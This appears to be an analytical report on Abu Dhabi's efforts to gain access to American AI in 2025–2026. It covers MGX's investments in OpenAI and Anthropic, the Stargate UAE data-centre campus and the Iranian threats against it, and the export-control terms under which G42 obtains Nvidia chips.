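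Large investors in private companies often negotiate further rights by contract, such as regular financial reports or a seat at board meetings. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2026 rounds, they mentioned no such rights for MGX and no promise to supply it with models, though MGX may have private terms. Some deals in the industry do have special terms. For example, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI depends on the company either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

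MGX's shares in Anthropic did not protect Abu Dhabi's access when an order from the American government led the company to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two weeks after it had announced MGX's latest investment. MGX still bought more shares in November. An investor that wanted shares mainly for access would probably have been put off, unless it considered the order a one-off. On chips, MGX's offer of help came from the Commerce Department, which said in July that it intended to look favourably on the firm's licence applications.

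### Why Anthropic took the money

According to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that year that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them.

In July 2025, Wired obtained an internal message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators" and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and wrote that without that money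 Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

Amodei hoped to limit the risk by accepting only "purely financial" investments, which would give the investors no leverage over the company. He doubted this would fully work, because a company that expects to need more money next year has a reason to keep its current investors happy even if they have no contractual power over it. He called this "soft power" and worried it would make other requests harder to refuse. He also suspected the largest investments might not be available without some of those concessions.

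Amodei described the wider problem as a "race to the bottom". If every American developer had refused Gulf money, none would have fallen behind the others by refusing. Once some accepted it, any developer that still refused would have less to spend on chips than its rivals. He wrote that Anthropic was in this position and that he wished it were not.

Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round within weeks. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund valued Anthropic's lead in business AI and coding (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025). Amodei met MGX in October, and four months later MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused the company of inconsistency for trying to keep AI away from repressive governments while Abu Dhabi was a part-owner.

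The soft power that worried Amodei depends on how many other investors are available, and in early 2026 Anthropic had plenty. It had first planned to raise $10 billion in its Series G but raised $30 billion, partly because so many investors wanted to join, so it could easily have replaced MGX. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its IPO and an accompanying private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion.

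Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year, so the company has little immediate need for MGX. But if investors lost enthusiasm for AI before the rest came due, a fund still willing to buy would have far more influence than it does now.

### Backing rivals and selling early

MGX's investments in several competing developers are weak evidence that it is betting on a decisive prize, because ordinary investors also back competing companies. Fidelity, Temasek and several other funds joined both OpenAI's March round and an Anthropic round in 2026.

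The gaps in MGX's portfolio are more informative. WAM's reports of MGX's 2026 board meetings mention no investment in a Chinese AI developer, and The National says that MGX plans to put up to 80 per cent of its portfolio into American projects. The apparent lack of Chinese holdings is slight evidence against the view that MGX only wants to own a share of the eventual winner, unless Abu Dhabi avoided them to please Washington. MGX also has no known stake in Google's main AI business, though Abu Dhabi could easily own part of it through Alphabet's publicly traded shares.

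MGX can also profit without any single AI company dominating. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it, and MGX owns part of both companies. According to WAM, directors at MGX's October 2026 board meeting noted how quickly SpaceX's revenue from such leasing was growing. If MGX cared only about these profits, it would have little reason to want either company to ruin the other, but its stakes are too small to stop them from trying.

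MGX's spokesperson discussed its Anthropic stake as a fund manager would, telling Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept the average price attractive. Anthropic's prospectus contains something close to the argument that AI offers a decisive prize. In thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But every buyer in the IPO had the same prospectus, so MGX's purchase does not show that it took the idea more seriously than the others did.

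MGX's board discussed early sales in October. This is some evidence that MGX behaves like a normal fund, since good early payments to clients help a manager raise the next fund. But WAM described the sales only as a possibility.

MGX does not seem to have been in a hurry to sell its Anthropic shares. Under the terms published before the offering grew, the seven founders were the only existing owners selling shares, and MGX ended up buying more. It may also be unable to sell most of its stake soon. Holders of more than 0.5 per cent of Anthropic face restrictions on selling for up to a year after the IPO, with exceptions for some shares.

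If MGX sold its shares to another Abu Dhabi fund, its clients would get their cash and the emirate would keep its stake in the company. A sale to unrelated investors would reduce that stake and suggest that Abu Dhabi was content to take an ordinary profit.

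## The Abu Dhabi AI campus and Stargate UAE

Abu Dhabi also seeks access to American AI by hosting it. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the American and Emirati governments signed an AI agreement and unveiled a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres in the emirate. At full size, that would equal a third of the AI compute in the United States at the start of 2026. Hosting is harder to undo than buying shares, because MGX could sell its stake in OpenAI to another fund, but G42 would struggle to find a buyer for a half-finished campus within range of Iranian missiles.

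### The bargain of May 2025

The United States' side of the bargain was mostly to let Nvidia ship its best chips to the UAE in large numbers and to let American companies run data centres there.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and stop anyone from diverting American technology to other countries. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters story from September 2026, adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, as G42 had already promised to do.

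In the US Commerce Department's release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the deal as a step towards "U.S. AI dominance", while Sheikh Tahnoon spoke of partnership and innovation. The Emirati government was evidently willing to sign an agreement that its partner promoted as a way to stay ahead of every other country, including the UAE.

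### The $1.4 trillion pledge

Two months earlier, Sheikh Tahnoon had gone to Washington, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia's chips. After Emirati officials met Trump, a White House official announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion over ten years in US AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing (Holland, *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion investment framework in US, White House says*). *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the pledge helped the UAE's case for chips.

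Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year, or about 26 per cent of the UAE's annual output of roughly $540 billion (Fortune, 2025). The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, so the Emiratis would have to add four times that amount every year to meet the pledge.

Nobody has published a schedule, and it isn't clear what counts. In July 2026 the Commerce Department valued Emirati direct investment at over $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Unless the total grew about thirtyfold in under three years, the department was measuring something different from the White House, possibly including promised investments.

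The data centres account for a small part of the $1.4 trillion pledge. Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion. At that price, matching the full 5 GW in the United States would cost $150 billion, or about 11 per cent of the pledge.

### How the matching works

There are three published versions of the matching term. Malay Mail (2025) reports that, when the deal was still a draft, sources told Reuters that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, drawing on Bloomberg, described a dollar-for-dollar match. The White House's version compares the size and power of the data centres, and is the only one that either government has endorsed.

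Even the official wording is open to dispute, because the UAE may finance a data centre without building it. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a New York site to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. Those 80 MW would not match the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. But if a minority investor can count a company's entire capacity, MGX's stake in Aligned Data Centers alone might match a large part of the campus's capacity.

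The Commerce Department treated the matching term as a real condition, which the UAE's general promise of $1.4 trillion did not satisfy. In October 2025 Lutnick was holding back Nvidia's export licences until the UAE finalised its investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay*. The department issued the first licences, for several billion dollars' worth of chips, only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount (Bloomberg, in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, 2025).

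Abu Dhabi may not have accepted worse-than-market terms, although the condition looks like paying twice for the same capacity. American data centres also earn rent, and MGX was buying them anyway. The condition costs the UAE something only if it would have preferred to invest the money elsewhere.

### The reported chip quota

In May 2025 Reuters and Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that a draft agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into the UAE each year. G42 would get 100,000 of them and American companies the rest. The arrangement would last until at least 2027, and Reuters' sources thought it might run until 2030. The White House and the Commerce Department gave no number when they announced the agreement, so the quota is best treated as a well-sourced draft figure.

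The chip quota fits the size of the campus. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a data centre of about 100 MW. At that rate, the 1.5 million chips allowed over three years would fill about 4.3 GW. G42's fifth would take up nearly 0.9 GW, and American companies would control the other 3.4 GW.

Actual approvals started far lower. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the first licences covered only American companies such as Oracle, leaving G42 waiting. In November 2025 G42 received permission for 35,000 chips, about a third of the annual number it had wanted. The UAE's ambassador to Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The July 2026 export rule temporarily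 let G42 buy chips without individual licences.

### From 5 GW to 200 MW

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the campus, though people often confuse the two. It is also the first foreign project of Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI infrastructure, mainly in the United States. Stargate UAE is to have 1 GW of capacity, and the partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026.

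The chip numbers below use Just Security's ratio, and the electricity figures assume that the data centres run at full power all year.

| Stage | Chips needed | Electricity per year | Share of UAE consumption in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | about 70,000 | 1.8 TWh | 1% | Due in 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | about 350,000 | 8.8 TWh | 5% | Under construction |
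| Whole campus, 5 GW | about 1,750,000 | 43.8 TWh | 25% | Planned, and under revision |

As of early December 2026, G42 and its partners do not appear to have announced that any of this capacity is running. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. The UAE Embassy had promised 500 MW in 2026, while OpenAI's figure was 200 MW. In late October, Andrea Zanon, an economic strategy adviser writing in The National, still described the 200 MW as expected and said it was unclear how far work had progressed. Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, a 2 December feature, includes praise for Stargate UAE as proof of the country's speed but mentions no working capacity.

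A lack of electricity is probably not delaying the development. Zanon reports that the UAE is building a solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. Together they could supply twice the power Stargate UAE needs, but less than half of what the full campus needs. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, which lets them build quickly.

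### Who runs it and who may use it

G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia will supply the computing systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Cisco will provide networking and security. The partners' announcements do not name an owner for the chips. Ownership may well be mixed, since the Commerce Department has approved shipments to both American companies and G42.

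The campus's computing power is mainly for American companies to use or sell. The Commerce Department reserved it for American hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run huge cloud networks, and for other approved cloud providers. These companies can sell services in the UAE and across the region. About half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the campus, so the potential market is much larger than the UAE.

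Emirati ministries and companies will therefore reach most of this capacity as customers. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and help the UAE use its tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has claimed that the finished first phase could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Neither statement guarantees the government a fixed share of the machines.

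The UAE can also run its own chips. G42 can use the ones it buys, and since July 2026 government agencies, including the defence ministry, have been able to import advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies do not automatically qualify for this exemption. A ministry could in principle own a small data centre and run any open-weight model there, but OpenAI's best models would still be available only from OpenAI and the companies it licenses.

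### What the host gains

The UAE's clearest gain is a local data-centre industry with foreign tenants. Fortune reported that Microsoft planned to invest $15.2 billion in the country and had already installed more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there under licences from the Biden administration. Such customers bring in money whether or not AI transforms the world. The campus will also create construction work, though a finished data centre employs few people for its cost.

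Local service is useful, but less so than the announcements suggest. A signal takes between a tenth and a fifth of a second to travel from the Gulf to the eastern United States and back, which is annoying in a spoken conversation but hardly noticeable when a chatbot spends ten seconds writing an answer. Many customers care more about where their data stays. *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that ADNOC plans to use OpenAI's software to combine geological data, drilling costs and oil demand forecasts, and hopes to prepare field plans in hours instead of months. An oil company might reasonably want to keep that information in the country.

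Data kept in Abu Dhabi can still be subject to American law. EnterpriseAM notes, in a discussion of G42's future, that American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever it is stored. The same law would apply to data that Oracle or OpenAI holds on the campus.

Some analysts think hosting also gives the Gulf leverage over its partners. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". He expects the region to become part of America's computing network, serving places that data centres in the United States cannot serve well. If he is right, an American president who cut off the UAE would also cut off American companies from their customers. How much that would deter a president depends on how quickly the companies could move their work elsewhere.

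### If relations broke down

Washington could do serious damage within days. It could order OpenAI to stop serving Emirati customers, much as its order of June 2026 led Anthropic to turn off two models for everyone. It could also block replacement chips and stop American companies from maintaining the software. The chips G42 already owned would keep working, so it could switch to Chinese open-weight models. With 35,000 chips, it could probably keep important public services running, but it could not easily add more.

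Abu Dhabi could cut the power, bar the American staff or seize the buildings. OpenAI would lose some capacity, but 200 MW is 1.3 per cent of American AI compute at the start of 2026, and 1 GW is less than 7 per cent. The company could move most of its customers to other data centres, perhaps with slower service for a while.

The model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, might be the most valuable thing in the buildings. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI would have to load its weights onto machines in Abu Dhabi to serve its models from there, so the UAE could in theory get a frontier model by seizing the machines. It would have to break the encryption before the operators erased the files, and the stolen model would gradually fall behind newer ones. After a seizure, no American developer would put weights in the country again.

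In the 1970s, Gulf governments gained control of oil operations that Western companies had built up, and the wells kept producing. The companies had already spent their money and could not move the oil fields. On the campus, much of what can't be moved is Emirati: the land, the buildings and the power stations. The Americans' most important contributions are new chips and better models, which they can stop sending. Abu Dhabi's bargaining position could therefore weaken as it builds, unless its partners come to need the capacity badly.

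The UAE's stronger threats come from its investments rather than from hosting data centres. It could stop financing American data centres or sell its shares in AI companies, and falling share prices would embarrass the US government. EnterpriseAM also points out that Microsoft and Silver Lake, as shareholders in G42, have a reason to lobby for its chip supply. They would probably help more in a dispute over licensing terms than in a serious break between the two governments.

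### The war reaches the data centres

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified the Bahrain strike by claiming that the site had supplied intelligence to the American military. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, when the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones.

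That loss is awkward for a country that advertises local storage. Amazon can move a customer's work to another country when a building burns, but a government that insists on keeping its records at home has fewer places to put the copies. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM about one remedy, a "digital embassy", in which a state keeps servers abroad under its own laws. Estonia already stores copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, and few countries may want to host foreign machines they cannot inspect.

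In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and had come under attack. Despite the threat, state-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

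In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking its plan for the campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres around the country to replace the single site. Officials were considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, and equipment to jam incoming drones. The most sensitive machines, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains in the northern emirates. The first phase would go ahead at the current site, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost.

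G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. The two accounts are compatible, since G42 can keep building the first gigawatt on schedule while the government reconsiders where to put the other four.

Spreading the sites out would make each attack less damaging, but every site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It would also make training large models harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. Answering users' questions is easier to split up, since each question can go to a different building. The partners have advertised Stargate UAE largely for answering questions, so dispersal would probably hurt its commercial use less than any hope of training frontier models there.

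The war also complicates the idea that hosting brings protection. Iran attacked American-operated data centres even though the United States was already fighting it, so their presence did not deter the strikes and may have prompted them. But a US president may find it harder to ignore an attack on a site full of American staff and equipment than one on an Emirati oil terminal. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's role in the war when it eased chip exports in July. It is hard to say how much the campus contributed to this goodwill, because the UAE was also a military partner.

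### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

The campus faced another possible setback in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had promoted national AI projects in public and knew Gulf leaders personally. Soliman said in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) that the existing deals should survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also assumed that Nvidia would honour its contracts, but expected stricter checks on who uses the chips and fewer showy announcements.

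Congress is a greater worry for Abu Dhabi than Nvidia's new management. The upheaval at Nvidia strengthened the case of lawmakers who wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, both called for such controls in November. The executive branch decides on licences, so even a hostile Congress might have trouble stopping shipments quickly. Stargate UAE's first chips are probably safe, but the later phases are more exposed because G42 would have to buy most of the chips for its share of those phases after its exemption lapses in April 2027.

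## G42's access to American chips and its price

To win the exemption that lapses in April 2027, G42 first had to give up most of its business with China.

### The break with China

In December 2023, G42 promised to drop Chinese suppliers including Huawei, which had sold it servers and other data-centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023). The US government had already blacklisted Huawei, and The New York Times had reported on G42's Chinese ties a few weeks before the promise.

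In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on that list, and the department often refuses to grant one. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), Gallagher alleged that G42 had extensive dealings with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

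A month later Peng Xiao said that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Gallagher welcomed the sale.

By July 2024 Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's former China fund, which still held shares in ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate takes over G42’s China fund*. Some of the Chinese investments therefore stayed under his oversight after G42 left China.

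ByteDance, which created TikTok, is also one of China's leading AI developers, so in 2024 Abu Dhabi still had a stake in a Chinese company that might succeed in AI. This is only slight evidence of hedging, because TikTok's advertising revenue also made ByteDance an attractive investment.

### Microsoft's money and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft (2024). Abu Dhabi could easily have provided the $1.5 billion itself, so Microsoft's endorsement was probably worth more to G42 than the money.

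Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 required negotiation with the Biden administration, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei's hardware from its AI systems, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the investment a positive development because it had pushed Huawei out.

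The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it binds Microsoft and G42 rather than their governments, though both governments helped shape it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had also consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the draft in response. The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, and to check who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

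The American government is not a party to this contract, so its main remedy for a breach would be to stop licensing chips.

### The regulated technology environment

The agreement led to what G42 calls its regulated technology environment, a set of controls on the data centres where it keeps advanced American chips. The controls are meant to prevent anyone from smuggling the chips to China, and to prevent Chinese customers from using them over the internet while they remain in Abu Dhabi.

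G42 uses only Western hardware, to avoid any hidden entry point that a Chinese manufacturer might have built in, according to Semafor. It screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. It also keeps the computing machines physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so an intruder who broke into a cooling controller would have no direct route to the AI chips.

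The software controls limit who can use the machines and record activity on them. G42 encrypts the computing systems and monitors them continuously for unusual activity. If a customer rented a few hundred chips to answer shoppers' questions and then ran thousands at full power for weeks, the customer might be training a large model. G42 could notice the change and investigate before the training finished.

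In February 2026 G42 announced plans to verify where its chips are and use cryptography to track how customers use them. American and Emirati officials would be able to check this information through a shared monitoring system. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's chips (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). The State Department said that by April the regulated environment was operating, but G42 and its American partners were still exploring the shared system (Bloomberg Law, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

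G42 originally wanted secure systems partly to keep foreign governments, including the American one, from accessing Emirati data. Semafor traces this work to the Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data stored abroad. Keeping data private is partly compatible with American monitoring of the chips, because officials could learn where a chip is and how heavily it is being used without reading the documents it processes. But the UAE, which wants to run its own AI, has still agreed to let another government monitor its machines.

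### The first 35,000 chips

These controls helped G42 get Nvidia chips under the Biden administration. Talal Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, told The National (2024) that the company had invested heavily for eight to twelve months to prepare for its first deployment. The Trump administration then scrapped the Biden-era rules, and G42 had to negotiate again. Semafor noted in October 2025 that G42's safeguards already met industry standards, so it had few improvements left to offer.

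On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips or their equivalents, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). G42 has to run its chips inside the regulated environment, according to its statement in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

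Two months earlier, Microsoft had received licences for the UAE covering computing power equal to 60,400 A100 chips. G42's allowance was for fewer chips but probably more computing power, because a GB300 is several times as powerful as an A100, which dates from 2020.

Washington has since become more generous to the Gulf. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). American-owned data centres will use up to 200,000 of them, and the rest will go to Qatar's state AI company, QAI. If the American centres take their full share, QAI will get almost three times what G42 received a year earlier. The newspaper also reported that Nvidia had reappointed Jensen Huang as chief executive, so its change of leadership may matter little to Gulf buyers.

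### The rule of July 2026

By the time Qatar got its chips, G42 no longer needed individual licences. The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that help determine which goods exporters can send without a licence. On 10 July 2026 it removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. It put the UAE in group A:5, which includes many of America's closest partners. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, compares the UAE's new treatment to that of European countries, South Korea and India.

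Buyers in A:5 countries can use the Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission to receive many sensitive goods without a separate licence. It covers some military equipment, satellites and machinery for the oil and nuclear industries. In the UAE, however, only government agencies and companies that the US Commerce Department has approved can use it.

The most advanced AI chips are subject to different rules. Exporters formally need a licence to send them anywhere in the world, but the department enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in places such as China. It does not normally enforce it for A:5 countries, so the UAE's move into that group would have let anyone in the country buy the chips freely. The department prevented this by naming the UAE as a country where the licence requirement still applies. It then listed the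 exceptions in a new annex, Supplement No. 8, in the Federal Register.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
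| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless they win approval | Only with approval | – |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They can also import equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres. Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX owns part of the company. G42 and Core42 can buy as many chips as they like while their exemption lasts, but American companies have the more secure position in Abu Dhabi.

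The promise to MGX appears in a single sentence of the rule's introduction. It covers chips and servers bound for the UAE, but officials could still refuse an application or change their minds.

The department expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications and $950 in paperwork a year. Industry analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the access could be worth billions of dollars. Both estimates could be right, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

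### Why Saudi Arabia has only a licence

Saudi Arabia started with the same number of chips as the UAE in November 2025. But Humain still depends on a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that such a licence "may be ephemeral".

Park gives several possible reasons for the difference. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status that only India shares. Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, like Qatar. The Commerce Department also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling, but Park does not know whether Humain has a similar arrangement. This may make Emirati controls easier for Washington to understand, whether or not they are stricter.

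The UAE also signed its AI agreement six months before Saudi Arabia did, but the timing cannot explain the whole difference, and Park herself advises caution about it. Ties to China do not clearly distinguish the two countries either. Huawei has run cloud services in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and the Abu Dhabi funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China.

The difference is smaller for G42 than for the UAE as a whole. G42's exemption will end unless someone extends it, so it resembles a generous licence. Even the UAE's place in A:5 is not permanent. The department made the July rule without public comment, as export control law allows, and could reverse it the same way.

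### Becoming an American company

Under Supplement No. 8, the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. The introduction to the rule gives the same date. One law firm gives 10 April, perhaps because it counted nine calendar months from the date the rule took effect; 6 April is 270 days from that date.

The condition about becoming American appears only in the introduction, under which the two firms will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to become "U.S. companies" by the deadline. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, so G42 could wait until early March to apply. The supplement itself makes no exception for a company that has become American, so G42 would need the department's notice even if it restructured completely.

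The department has not defined what counts as a US company. EnterpriseAM suggests that G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American company. It could also put its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board. Incorporating in Delaware would require only legal work and a filing fee, but a majority sale could end Emirati control.

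If an American company bought 51 per cent of G42, Abu Dhabi could keep up to 49 per cent of the profits, but the new owner would normally choose the directors and decide which customers came first. Emirati ministries might get better chips, but from a company they no longer controlled. A more complicated sale could let G42's owners keep a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do with far less than half the shares. The Commerce Department would then have to decide whether a company with American shareholders and Emirati voting control counted as American.

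Some evidence suggests that Emirati leaders would accept a real change of ownership. In July, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become a US company mostly owned by American investors. In September, G42 was holding preliminary talks about bringing in an American majority shareholder, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. It was also considering a new company in the United States but had made no final decision.

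Given these reports, the department may simply have written down what the Emiratis had already offered, although EnterpriseAM describes the condition as a threat to G42. If so, Abu Dhabi volunteered to give up control in exchange for access, at least in conversation, but the offer committed it to little without a named buyer and price.

According to EnterpriseAM, officials may also have wanted to keep their options open in case American technology leaked to China, or to have something to bargain with later. It adds that the Trump administration likes to own parts of important companies. The administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special rights over the company.

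American ownership would hurt G42's sales of "sovereign AI" to governments and companies in the Middle East and Africa. G42 promises these customers that they can use its computing power while keeping political and legal control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" this pitch, because the customers' data would come within reach of American law. Emirati leaders would also lose a company that they present as proof that a Gulf state can matter in AI.

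Park expects Abu Dhabi to seek a renewal rather than restructure G42. A renewal would be the sensible first move, since it might preserve both Abu Dhabi's control of the company and G42's access to American chips. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties and kept assessing options that supported its long-term objectives, which rules out very little. By early December neither G42 nor the Commerce Department appeared to have announced a decision.

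If the exemption lapsed, Abu Dhabi would still have access to chips. G42 could keep the ones already in its data centres and apply for licences to buy more. The eight American companies would keep importing chips for their own Emirati data centres, and government agencies could buy some for themselves. The agencies probably could not pass chips to G42, because their exemption does not extend to contractors. Emirati leaders therefore face a choice between keeping control of G42 and getting chips faster and with more certainty.

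G42 has worked with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but all three are American, so they would not free it from this choice. In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying" (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). If the same is true of G42, it has little to bargain with except its money and Washington's goodwill.

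### What Washington was paying for

The July rule cites the war with Iran, which probably explains the rule's timing. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its officials had sought better export treatment for years, and they got a warmer reception from the White House when they asked again after the war began. But Washington approved G42's first 35,000 chips under Trump three months before the war, so it must have had other reasons for that approval.

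Investment is part of the price of G42's access to American chips. Helberg mentioned the $1.4 trillion pledge when he praised G42 to Congress, and the Commerce Department had linked the first licences to Emirati spending on American data centres.

G42's security measures were probably necessary, since officials would have struggled to defend selling chips to a company that could not account for them. But the measures were evidently not enough by themselves, because G42 already had most of them when the department left it out of the first licences. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in July that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure.

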